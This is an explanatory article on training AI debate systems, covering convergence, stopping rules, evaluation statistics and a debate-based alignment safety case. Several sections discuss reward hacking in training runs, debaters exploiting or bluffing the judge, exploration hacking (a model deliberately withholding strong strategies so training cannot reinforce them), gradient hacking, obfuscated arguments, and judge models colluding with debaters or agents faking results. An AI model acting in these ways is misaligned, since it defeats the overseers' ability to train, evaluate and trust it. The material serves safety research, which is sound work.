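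Chen and colleagues included a small debate experiment in which GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading questions. They added noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, made the debaters' choice of words more random, or did both. Doing both produced more correct verdicts than ordinary debate (one-sided p = 0.045), but since they tried three variations, a result that weak could easily be chance. Because they trained no models, the experiment also doesn't test whether noise stabilises training.

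### From single responses to debates

The guarantees for Nash-MD, EGPO and Nash Prox cover single responses, where each model answers a prompt once without seeing the other's answer. A debater's second speech depends on what its opponent has said, so a strategy has to specify a reply to every possible exchange. The proposer and critic also have different tasks, whereas EGPO relies on the two players being interchangeable. Assigning the roles at random restores that symmetry if each strategy covers both roles, but this makes the strategies more complicated.

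*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) comes closer, proving that a self-play algorithm with a KL penalty converges to equilibrium when the judge compares two complete conversations. But the two models hold separate conversations and never reply to each other, so the judge's task is more like comparing two consultants than judging a debate.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies games in which players act in turn and affect each other's later options. Bandit feedback means that players learn only the results of the moves they made, just as debaters don't learn from a verdict how an argument they left out would have fared. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) studies one-move games in which players also see their opponent's move, as debaters do. No theorem yet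 guarantees last-iterate convergence for language models trained on multi-turn debates with human verdicts.

### Learning rates

The most direct evidence from a debate run is that Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate fourfold for stability, but they don't report what happened at the higher rate. In the three-style example with η = 5, one loop near the equilibrium takes about 22 updates and multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 2.4. With η cut to a quarter of that, a loop takes about 87 updates and multiplies the distance by about 1.25.

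Lowering the learning rate alone never makes the players spiral in towards the equilibrium. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) explains that in the limit of infinitely small steps, they circle it forever at a constant KL divergence. A slow cycle can also look like convergence in a short run. A lower rate is most useful with a KL penalty, because even a weak penalty can pull the model back when updates are small.

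Guan and Hou recommend a similar combination for future work on prover–estimator debate, with a slower learning rate for the prover and a stricter KL penalty, but they haven't tested it. In their runs, the prover barely changed from its starting point, so cycling probably didn't cause the failure to converge.

### Shared or separate weights

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that two roles sharing weights may interfere with each other's learning. Guan and Hou gave each role its own copy of the weights and updated the estimator in every iteration but the prover only in every fifth. This gives the estimator time to adapt before the prover changes again, which should make its training target steadier. But nobody has compared shared and separate weights in otherwise identical debate runs.

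A less demanding measure is to calculate each role's average reward separately, as Wells and colleagues did. Their algorithm ran eight debates on each question and reinforced a speech according to how far its reward exceeded the average. Suppose the critic wins seven of the eight. An average shared by both roles would be 0.5, so all seven winning critiques would look good and all seven losing proposals would look equally bad. With separate averages, the one successful proposal scores 0.875 above the proposer's average of 0.125, while the seven winning critiques score only 0.125 above the critic's average.

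Small tests suggested that this helped, though Wells and colleagues give no figures. It makes the training signal less noisy but doesn't change which style beats which, so it wouldn't prevent a cycle.

### Past checkpoints as opponents

A debater that practises only against its latest copy can forget how to beat older styles. To prevent this, a developer can keep a pool of checkpoints and draw some opponents from it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives pseudo-code in which the learner faces an opponent sampled from a mixture of earlier ones. The oracle in Chen and colleagues responds to the opponent's whole history, which is a theoretical argument for using such a pool.

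In the three-style example without a KL penalty, a model that trains only against the average of its past versions spirals outwards faster than one that trains against its current version. The average lags behind the current model, so the model keeps adjusting to counter styles it no longer uses. With a penalty of β = 0.02, training against the average does converge, but eventually more slowly than training against the current version with the same penalty. A developer would probably mix past versions with the current one as opponents and keep the KL penalty.

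No published debate run appears to have tested such a pool. The mixed results with fixed critics are only loosely relevant, because a pool gains new opponents during training. A pool also needs more resources than ordinary self-play, since the developer has to store old checkpoints and load them to generate debates, so a few checkpoints from well-separated points in training are probably better than many that argue in almost the same way.

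## Deciding when to stop a training run

If a training run goes too far, a developer who has saved checkpoints can return to an earlier one and lose only computing time. The developer therefore doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment, but knowing which checkpoint to return to is hard.

### Fixed budgets and reward curves

The simplest rule is to choose the number of training steps in advance. This requires no measurements and removes the temptation to stop when the results happen to look good. But it ignores what happens during the run, and a number that suited one run may be wrong for the next. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models learning to write code by reinforcement learning. They found that the step at which detectable reward hacking became dominant varied substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs. How often a model hacked at the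 start did not by itself determine when this happened.

SimHack is a simulator that learns from a few smaller runs and predicts when hacking is likely to take over under a new training recipe. The researchers used it to find curricula that trained 96.6% longer without hacking on the same set of scenarios. A developer training debaters could set the training budget near the early end of the predicted range. But the method covers only hacking that someone can detect.

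Another simple rule is to stop when the reward levels off. A plateau shows that the debaters have stopped finding new ways to please the judge, but the ways they found may have been dishonest. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a run without debate in which an evaluator model supplied the rewards. The researchers kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, and accuracy eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. A developer waiting for the reward to level off would have continued training despite the drop.

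### Why a level self-play win rate shows nothing

Reward curves are even less informative in debate, because one side's gain is the other's loss. When a model debates a copy of itself and the sides are assigned at random, it wins half its debates however good it is. A proposer's win rate against a critic can change, but a level rate means either that both roles are improving at the same pace or that neither is learning.

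Cross-play can tell these possibilities apart. This invented example pairs proposers and critics from three points in a run, and each cell gives the proposer's win rate.

| | Proposer at 20% of the run | Proposer at 25% | Proposer at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at 20% of the run | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Critic at 25% | 46% | 50% | 55% |
| Critic at 30% | 42% | 46% | 50% |

Both roles are still learning, even though the self-play results on the diagonal stay at 50%. The proposer's win rate rises from left to right along each row, so later proposers do better against the same critic, and it falls from top to bottom down each column, so later critics do better against the same proposer.

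Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a map of this kind for a run in which the critic had a 100-word limit. Their frozen judge model decided every debate. As in the example, columns are proposers, rows are critics, and each cell's colour shows the proposer's win rate. Along the rows, later proposers did better until about 40% of the way through the run. Down the columns, later critics did better for roughly the first 25%. Beyond those points, neither trend was consistent. This suggests that learning had largely stopped, which fits the plateau in the proposer's accuracy at about 40% of the run. The researchers saw no clear cycles.

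Each checkpoint in their map faced only opponents from the same point in training or from 5% of the run earlier or later. A comparison this narrow can miss a cycle. In the earlier example with three styles of argument and no KL penalty, every version beats the one from four updates before it. The model after 24 updates wins 52.4% of its debates against the model after 20, but only 48.5% against the model after 8. A developer should therefore include some much older opponents. Detecting differences this small takes thousands of debates.

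When debaters are assigned their sides, the developer can hold a tournament among checkpoints, as Arnesen and colleagues did. They had each pair of models debate every question twice, swapping sides, because one answer is often easier to defend. They summarised the results as Elo ratings. A single rating per checkpoint can hide a cycle, since three models would all get the same rating if the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. The full table of win rates is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop.

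A cross-play plateau shows that the debaters have stopped getting better at winning before this judge, but not that they win honestly. The map will be just as flat if a critic wins every debate by denouncing the proposal.

### Limits on drift from the starting model

A developer can also stop when the KL divergence from the starting model reaches a limit. Measuring it requires no known answers. The case for a limit comes mainly from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who studied ordinary RLHF. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, and fitted smaller reward models to its preferences. When they trained a language model against a small reward model, the score from the large one first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

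R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

R is the gain in true score over the starting model, and α and β are constants estimated from the data. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

R′(d) = α − β log d − β = 0.

This gives log d* = α/β − 1, so the best distance and the best KL are

d* = e^(α/β − 1) and KL* = e^(2(α/β − 1)).

The second derivative, −β/d, is negative, so this is a maximum. Substituting d* back into the curve gives a peak gain of βd*.

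The same formula shows how much gain is lost if the limit is badly chosen. If training stops at c times the best KL, the gain is √c(1 − ½ log c) times its peak, whatever α and β are.

| KL at the end of training, relative to the best KL | Share of the peak gain kept |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| About 7.4 times | 0% |

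The limit therefore needn't be exact, and stopping too early by a given factor costs less than stopping too late.

A developer can't know α and β in advance, because estimating them requires true scores from a comparable run, which the developer lacks. Their values also change with the reward model. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could treat α as constant across reward model sizes, but β changed with size. Both also varied with the amount of preference data, though less regularly. Small errors in either value matter because the best KL grows exponentially with α/β. With α = 1, the best KL is about 20 nats if β is 0.4 and about 41 if β is 0.35.

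A KL limit from one training method doesn't transfer to another. Choosing the best of 60,000 sampled answers gives a KL of about 10 nats, whereas reinforcement learning uses far more KL for a similar improvement. Using GPT-4's preferences as the true score, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same form of curve does fit methods related to DPO. This makes the curve relevant to debaters like those of Arnesen and colleagues, although nobody appears to have fitted it to debate.

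Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a rule for adjusting the limit when the amount of preference data changes. In their mathematical model, the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this bound. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6.

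In those experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and the best achievable gain did grow roughly as √(log M). But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a language model on the rewards. Their result can guide how a limit should change with more verdicts, but it doesn't provide the limit itself.

Refitting the judge should allow more drift. If k refits divide the distance d equally and the constants stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

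R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The best distance and the peak gain are then both k times as large as before. Four refits would therefore quadruple the gain, which seems too optimistic. Wolf and colleagues found that gains shrank after the third round, and Gao and colleagues expected their formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

KL is also an imperfect measure of how much a debater's behaviour has worsened. A small, well-targeted change, such as learning one effective false accusation, can increase KL very little, while a harmless change in wording can increase it a lot. A KL limit is a reasonable outer bound on training, but a developer also needs to measure whether the verdicts are right.

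### Known answers and fresh human judges

Judge accuracy on a probe set measures the problem directly. If it falls, something has gone wrong, even if the reward and win rates look good. But when a proposer chooses its own answers, a rule based only on the judge can stop training too soon. It would have done so in the run by Wells and colleagues, where the proposals kept improving.

The result depends on which questions are in the probe set. Arnesen and colleagues divided their test questions by whether the starting debater chose the right answer when it could pick a side. It did so on 66% of them. The fitted judge was right in 82.5% of debates on those questions and 65.7% of debates on the hard questions, which the starting debater got wrong, or about 77% overall. If 66% of the questions in the real task were hard, the same judge would be right only about 71% of the time. On the original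 mix, a 6-point drop in accuracy confined to hard questions would lower overall accuracy by only 2 points.

If a model gives the training verdicts, the developer can have people judge a sample of the latest debates and count how often they agree with the model. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answers to do this, and it can reveal tricks that work only on the model. But agreement changes less than accuracy does. If people and the model are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68% of debates. If the model's accuracy falls to 70%, agreement falls only to 62%. Detecting this drop through agreement takes about three times as many debates as measuring accuracy directly. And if debaters discover a trick that fools both people and the model, agreement can rise while accuracy falls.

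### Can anyone identify the best checkpoint?

Without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy peaked. Kenton and colleagues therefore prefer a training method that stays near its peak accuracy, so the exact stopping point matters less.

The alternative is to use questions with known answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports that stopping when validation accuracy peaks can avoid the collapse, but the evaluator remains as easy to fool as before. Including true answers for 1% of the training prompts stabilised the run and prevented the collapse.

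The disagreement is over whether a judge's mistakes on checkable questions resemble its mistakes on the real task. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, exploitation carried over easily to new problems, so a trick learned on real questions may also show up on the probe set. But those problems were all mathematical, and a debater that learns to flatter the judge's political opinions might never do so on a mathematics question.

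Relying on a method that keeps accuracy near its peak involves a similar assumption. According to Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits transfer to tasks without known answers. The two approaches work well together. If accuracy stays near its peak, choosing a slightly wrong checkpoint loses little accuracy, and the developer can use the probe set to detect a drop.

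Choosing the checkpoint with the highest probe score also biases the estimate of its accuracy upward. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true judge accuracy of 75%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 433 questions. The highest score will be about 79% on average, purely by luck. Testing all the checkpoints on the same questions reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

Kenton and colleagues partly guarded against this when they looked for the peak of each run. They pooled results from neighbouring steps and chose the step with the highest lower bound on accuracy rather than the highest accuracy. This favours checkpoints whose results are good and well measured. A developer should still test the chosen checkpoint on questions that weren't used to choose it.

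### How many verdicts it takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every accuracy figure. For n independent questions and an accuracy of p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With the 433 questions that Arnesen and colleagues used and an accuracy of 77%, this gives

√(0.77 × 0.23/433) ≈ 0.020.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4 percentage points, so an observed accuracy of 77% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 73% to 81%.

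Detecting a small fall takes far more questions. Suppose judge accuracy drops from 75% to 73%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a 5% false alarm rate, the developer needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.73 × 0.27)/0.02² ≈ 7,500

independent verdicts for each checkpoint. At three to ten minutes each, people would need 375 to 1,250 hours per checkpoint.

Pairing makes the comparison cheaper. The developer has both checkpoints debate the same questions and looks only at how the results differ on each one. Some questions are hard for the judge whichever checkpoint argues, and their difficulty cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's being right with one checkpoint and with the other, the expression in the second bracket above falls by

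2ρ√(0.75 × 0.25 × 0.73 × 0.27).

| Correlation ρ | Share of questions on which the judge is right with only one checkpoint | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5% | 7,500 |
| 0.5 | 19.3% | 3,800 |
| 0.8 | 7.7% | 1,500 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Neighbouring checkpoints are more alike than most pairs of models, so the reduction may be larger for them. Kotawala also warns that users of several common calculators can easily get half the correct number of questions, because they apply the correction for pairing to a formula that covers only one of the two models.

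A debate can also turn out differently when the same checkpoint repeats it. Holding several debates on each question and averaging the results reduces this noise. In an example by Miller, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More repetitions can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

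All these figures were calculated as if the questions were independent. But the 433 questions covered fewer stories, and questions about the same story can be easy or hard together. Miller found that accounting for such groups increased the standard error by 10% on one reading test and tripled it on another. The margin is therefore at least 4 points.

The developer can check the whole procedure by measuring the same checkpoint twice and comparing the results as if they came from two different checkpoints. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test. If the procedure often shows a difference, its error bars are too small. The paper cites a finding that typical evaluation methods give standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

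It also fixes bounds in advance for deciding that two models are equivalent, which helps in recognising a plateau. A test that is too small can miss a real change, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that accuracy has levelled off. To claim a plateau, a developer could require the whole 95% interval for the change to lie within 2 points of zero. With 433 paired questions and a correlation of 0.8, the interval extends 2.6 points either side of the estimate, so no result could meet this requirement.

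### Looking more than once

Repeated testing raises the false alarm rate. Suppose a developer compares two equally good checkpoints, checks the results after each tenth of the questions, and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false alarm is then about 19%, as the statistician Klim McPherson calculated for medical trials in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* explains that a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten checks brings the overall rate back to 5%. McPherson also stressed that researchers should fix the number and timing of checks in advance.

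If ten checkpoints are each tested at the 5% level on separate questions, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Testing each at the 0.5% level keeps that chance just under 5%.

Sequential tests allow the developer to look after every question. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, use a method that works like a betting account. It starts at 1, and after question t its value becomes

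E_t = E_(t−1)(1 + λz_t).

To test whether judge accuracy has fallen, the developer can compare the judge's verdicts on the same questions with the old and new checkpoints. For each question, let z be 1 if the judge was right with the old checkpoint and wrong with the new one, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 otherwise. The developer starts an account at 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λz after each question, choosing the bet λ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the result. If accuracy hasn't fallen, the account doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the developer can therefore declare a fall as soon as the account reaches 20, however often they have checked it.

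With λ = 0.25, each question that counts against the new checkpoint multiplies the account by 1.25, and each that counts in its favour multiplies it by 0.75. If accuracy falls from 75% to 73% and the correlation is 0.8, the account reaches 20 after about 1,150 questions on average. A 10-point fall, with 13% of questions counting against the new checkpoint and 3% in its favour, takes only about 150 questions.

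The size of the bet matters. If accuracy falls by the same 2 points but the correlation is only 0.5, an account that always bets 0.25 shrinks on average because the losses are too frequent. A bet of about 0.1 would work but would take several thousand questions. Kuang and Xia's method adjusts the bet according to earlier results, so there is no need to guess the right size.

A related tool is the confidence sequence, a running range for the accuracy itself. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this range stays valid whenever the evaluator decides to stop. However, Kotawala found that allowing a stop at any time roughly doubled the threshold for declaring two models different.

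### A complete example

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when a program that repeatedly rewrites itself should accept a new version. In each round, the current program and its proposed replacements attempt the same tasks. The round ends when a replacement is accepted, when none is found to be better, or when the budget runs out before a decision, in which case the current program stays. All rounds share one limit on the chance of error. In six recorded runs, the rule needed an average of 19.4% of the possible scores and made no wrong decisions.

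A developer could adapt this to debaters that argue for assigned answers before a judge model trained on human verdicts. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has tested the rule.

1. Before training, the developer sets aside 18,000 probe questions with known answers, as similar as possible to the real task.
2. The developer saves and tests a checkpoint when the KL from the starting model reaches 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 nats. Training ends after the last of these, whatever the results. If the curve found by Gao and colleagues holds and its peak lies in this range, at least one checkpoint will keep about 98% of the peak gain.
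3. At each test, the new checkpoint and the last accepted one each debate a copy of themselves on the same questions, up to a maximum of 3,000. The questions are new each time, and the judge model gives the verdicts. The starting model counts as accepted at the beginning.
4. The developer keeps two betting accounts, one that grows when the new checkpoint does better and one that grows when it does worse. Six tests with two accounts each make 12 chances of error. To limit the total to 5%, an account must reach 12/0.05 = 240.
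5. If the new checkpoint is better, the developer accepts it and continues training. If it is worse, the developer stops and returns to the last accepted checkpoint. If neither account reaches 240, the accepted checkpoint stays the same and training continues.
6. After two undecided tests in a row, the developer runs cross-play among all the saved checkpoints. If the newest no longer beats the older ones, training ends. If it still does, the debaters are becoming more persuasive without making the judge measurably more accurate, and the developer reads transcripts for signs of exploitation before continuing.
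7. Whenever the developer accepts a checkpoint, people judge 300 of its debates, which takes 15 to 50 hours. If their agreement with the judge model has fallen sharply since the start, the developer pauses training and refits the judge. A sample this small can reliably detect only a fall of about 11 points.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a bet of 0.25, the test has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change in accuracy within 3,000 questions. Each test requires up to 6,000 debates, compared with the roughly 10,000 transcripts that Arnesen and colleagues judged in each training round. A developer with fewer probe questions could reuse them in a new random order each time if it used the version of the test that Wang and colleagues designed for a fixed set of tasks. The 5% limit would then apply only to accuracy on those questions.

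An invented run shows how the rule works.

| KL at the test | Result | Questions used | Accepted checkpoint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | Better | 750 | 5 nats |
| 10 nats | Better | 2,100 | 10 nats |
| 20 nats | Undecided | 3,000 | 10 nats |
| 40 nats | Worse | 1,400 | 10 nats |

The developer stops at 40 nats, after using 7,250 of the 18,000 questions, and keeps the checkpoint from 10 nats. The developer can then use the remaining questions to get a fresh estimate of that checkpoint's accuracy.

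## What must be shown before training is called complete

A stopping rule based on judge accuracy finds the best checkpoint the developer has tested. It can't show that the debaters play as well as they could, and the theory predicts honest answers only when they play nearly that well. Debaters may stop improving while they are still far from that point.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute set out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical agent that does AI research inside the company that built it, and the main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results. The agent learns through debate, with verdicts from a judge model that imitates human judges.

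### Four claims

The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in the setting where it works.

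A policy here means a model's whole way of arguing, across all questions. The first claim is demanding because the equilibrium must be global. At a local equilibrium, the kind of small changes that training makes no longer help either debater, but a very different way of arguing might.

| Claim | Proposed evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Global equilibrium | A proof that efficient models can reach one, shrinking returns from training, and evidence that the models aren't neglecting better strategies | No reliable test for neglected strategies |
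| Few errors at equilibrium | A proof about the debate rules, and trial debates that compare human verdicts with known answers | People may make different mistakes on questions nobody can check |
| Few errors in deployment | Further debate training while the agent works | Retraining comes too late if one error is disastrous |
| Limited harm | Expert analysis of how the agent could do harm, and a calculation of how many bad actions it could take | The agent might coordinate its bad actions |

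Published training runs support only part of the first claim. In the mathematics runs by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy levelled off and later checkpoints stopped beating earlier ones, as they would at a local equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that training can find a global equilibrium in a reasonable time. Algorithms can quickly solve games of this type if they are small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that. Turning a model's intuitions into step-by-step arguments might also require enormous argument trees.

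### Strategies that never get tried

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a speech only after the model has produced it. Suppose a critic would win far more debates by constructing counterexamples, but does so in only one speech in a million. If the critic speaks once in each of 100,000 debates, the chance that even one counterexample appears is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

In the other 90% of runs, the rewards level off without the critic ever trying counterexamples, its best strategy. Cross-play wouldn't reveal this, because none of the checkpoints uses them.

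A capable model that understands how training works might also deliberately avoid a highly rewarded strategy so that training can't reinforce it. This is called exploration hacking. A debater might, for example, withhold good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main reason a run could settle on the wrong behaviour, but they call that view mostly a hunch. They also have no good evidence against the more ordinary possibility that optimisation gets stuck. They set aside gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own weight updates, by assuming that the model being trained isn't extremely superhuman.

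The developer therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. This is a better-defined problem than deciding whether a model is scheming, because the developer only has to estimate how much more reward the model could get. But the guarantee's usefulness depends on the reward. If the judge falls for bluffs, more thorough exploration will find better bluffs, as the critics without word limits did.

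### Searching for unclaimed reward

One proposed check is to hold the proposer fixed and train the critic further. If the proposer's average reward then falls, say from 0.60 to 0.45, the critic had better replies available and the run was not at equilibrium. If the reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence that the proposer was not exploration hacking.

That evidence seems fairly weak, because the critic might still miss its best replies. The check can therefore show that a run is unfinished, but not that it is finished. It also reveals little about what the proposer has withheld. Suppose the proposer's usual arguments win 40% of debates against the best possible critic, and arguments it never uses would win 60%. If the critic is already that good, training it further leaves the win rate at 40%, and the proposer passes. To find the missing arguments, the developer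 would have to train the proposer against a fixed critic, and a proposer that withheld them before could withhold them again.

To help with this, the developer can draw many arguments from a different, trusted model and keep the one that scores best, much as Arcadia Alignment did. If that argument scores higher than the trained proposer's, the proposer has missed something it should have been able to find. The comparison sets only a minimum standard, since a weaker trusted model may never produce the best strategies available to the proposer.

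Buhl and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, and analysing the weights for signs that some extra training data would have an unusually large effect. Another idea is to build models that deliberately exploration hack, then see which training methods overcome it. They strongly expect that a guarantee will require new techniques for examining a model's internals. As of their May 2025 sketch, they didn't know how to obtain a reliable guarantee and called this a major gap.

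Later theoretical work defines the target more precisely, as a kind of equilibrium at which answers are mostly correct, and suggests how a developer could recognise it from the rewards. It also addresses a problem that would remain even if the debaters explored everything.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate from the 2018 proposal, Bob always knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. That assumption is reasonable in a theory that gives debaters unlimited computing power, but real models have to search for the error. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find.

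Suppose x is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both debaters can quickly test that x isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors efficiently. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false but not which. At most two ranges contain a factor, so if the opponent challenges one at random, it will contain no factor at least 80% of the time. Even if the opponent picks a range that does contain one, the dishonest debater can divide that range into ten more.

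If a debater can win only by finding the flaw in a dishonest opponent's argument, the dishonest debater can win even when both play as well as their computing power allows. More training would not fix this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) report in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation also arose without prompting in an earlier experiment, and they designed a form of debate to prevent it.

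This is the format that Guan and Hou used, in which a prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims, and an estimator says how probable they are. The prover then picks one subclaim, states whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim in the same way. This continues until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. At that last level the prover's reward is

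a(v − p),

where p is the estimator's probability and v is 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 if not. The prover sets a to 1 by calling the estimate too low, −1 by calling it too high, and 0 by accepting it. The estimator receives the opposite reward. If the estimator gave a claim 90% and the prover called that too high, the prover gains 0.9 when the judge rejects the claim and loses 0.1 when the judge accepts it.

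At earlier levels, v comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the prover can earn a reward by exposing an inconsistency in the estimator's probabilities. The reward at stake increases with each level so that an honest prover that loses reward early can recover it when the inconsistency is exposed.

Now suppose that exactly one of the ten ranges contains factors. The estimator can give each assertion a 90% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false. The prover can't tell which one either. If it calls an estimate too low, it expects to earn

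0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

and calling the estimate too high also earns zero on average. The prover forfeits one more reward, which it can earn only if its answer agrees with the estimator's initial opinion, because the estimator knows that x isn't prime. The estimator has beaten the argument without finding the flaw.

### Why some correct arguments lose

The same rules make it easier to reject a correct argument. If a sound proof has 100 essential steps, the estimator can say that exactly one is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. This rejects the whole proof, but the estimator is off by only one percentage point on each step, so the prover gains very little by challenging any one of them.

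Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. An argument is stable with factor s if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being misjudged,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ sδ.

The proof has s = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion wrong every time. An example of an argument with s = 4 is the claim that most studies show a drug works, when two thirds of them do. To remove the majority, the estimator has to count a quarter of the favourable studies as wrong. Even if it spreads the probability of error evenly, it must give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong before the conclusion can change every time.

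If the prover can't find a stable argument, it loses on average even when its answer is right, because the protocol can't distinguish its argument from an obfuscated one. The estimator can still defeat false arguments, stable or not, so stability is necessary for useful answers but not for safe ones. The need for stable arguments could still be a serious limitation for AI research, where some conclusions depend on long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

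The condition changed in July 2026. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. The corrected version limits the overall chance of error in each subclaim, as in the formula above.

### How close to equilibrium is close enough

The theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a policy and the other then gives its best response. Here the prover commits first. Let d be the number of times the argument is split. The prover answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time if

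- neither player can gain as much as ε/s^(d+1) by changing policy, and
- the prover can find stable arguments, and can answer all their subclaims, with each ability failing on at most a share ε/s^(d+1) of questions.

With s = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees accuracy above 95%, but both limits are 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, while the reward at the last level can be as large as 1. If the total reward varied between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, the developer would need about 6.6 million debates to measure its average with a standard error of 0.00004. A flat reward curve from an ordinary run is far too imprecise to show that the limits are met. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Debaters further from equilibrium could still be accurate, though the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

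Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the prover's average reward can reveal whether training has succeeded. Against an estimator close to its best response, the average reward V satisfies

V ≤ P/s^(d+1) + c,

where P is the share of correct answers and c allows for the estimator's remaining imperfections. In the example, if V is 0.0037 and c is 0.0001, P must be at least 256 × 0.0036, or 92%. This would let a developer infer accuracy without knowing any correct answers. However, a dishonest prover can earn just as much from a weak estimator, so the developer first has to show that the estimator is near its best. That again requires some assurance that it has explored its options.

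Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update to keep the estimator close to its best response. Guan and Hou did this, but their small models still failed to converge. A large estimator could also need a lot of compute. The proven upper bound on that compute grows in proportion to q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split, so going from two subclaims to ten multiplies the bound by about 84 million.

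### Mistakes that remain at equilibrium

The theorem assumes that the judge's answers on the final claims are right. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. The developer has to show that people make few systematic mistakes and that the judge model imitates them without adding many of its own. A capable judge model might collude with the debaters and misrepresent human judgement on purpose.

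People can also judge every small claim correctly and still reach a false conclusion. A prover might use the same word in different senses in different parts of its argument, and a judge who sees only one small claim wouldn't notice. Some older debate rules penalise such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

### Training that never stops

Debaters that perform well in training may behave differently in deployment, because the questions change or because they were only pretending to cooperate. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep training the agent while it works. It runs in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and they expect a run of that length to replace one to two weeks of human work. A debate evaluates every action, and training updates the agent after every k actions. At the end of the run, the agent sends out a report resembling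 a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

This works only in a low-stakes setting, where a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost compared with what an aligned system would have achieved. Up to k bad decisions can pass before the next update, so ρk has to be small compared with everything at stake. If the reward is perfect, online training can keep the total loss over T decisions to the order of

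ρk√T.

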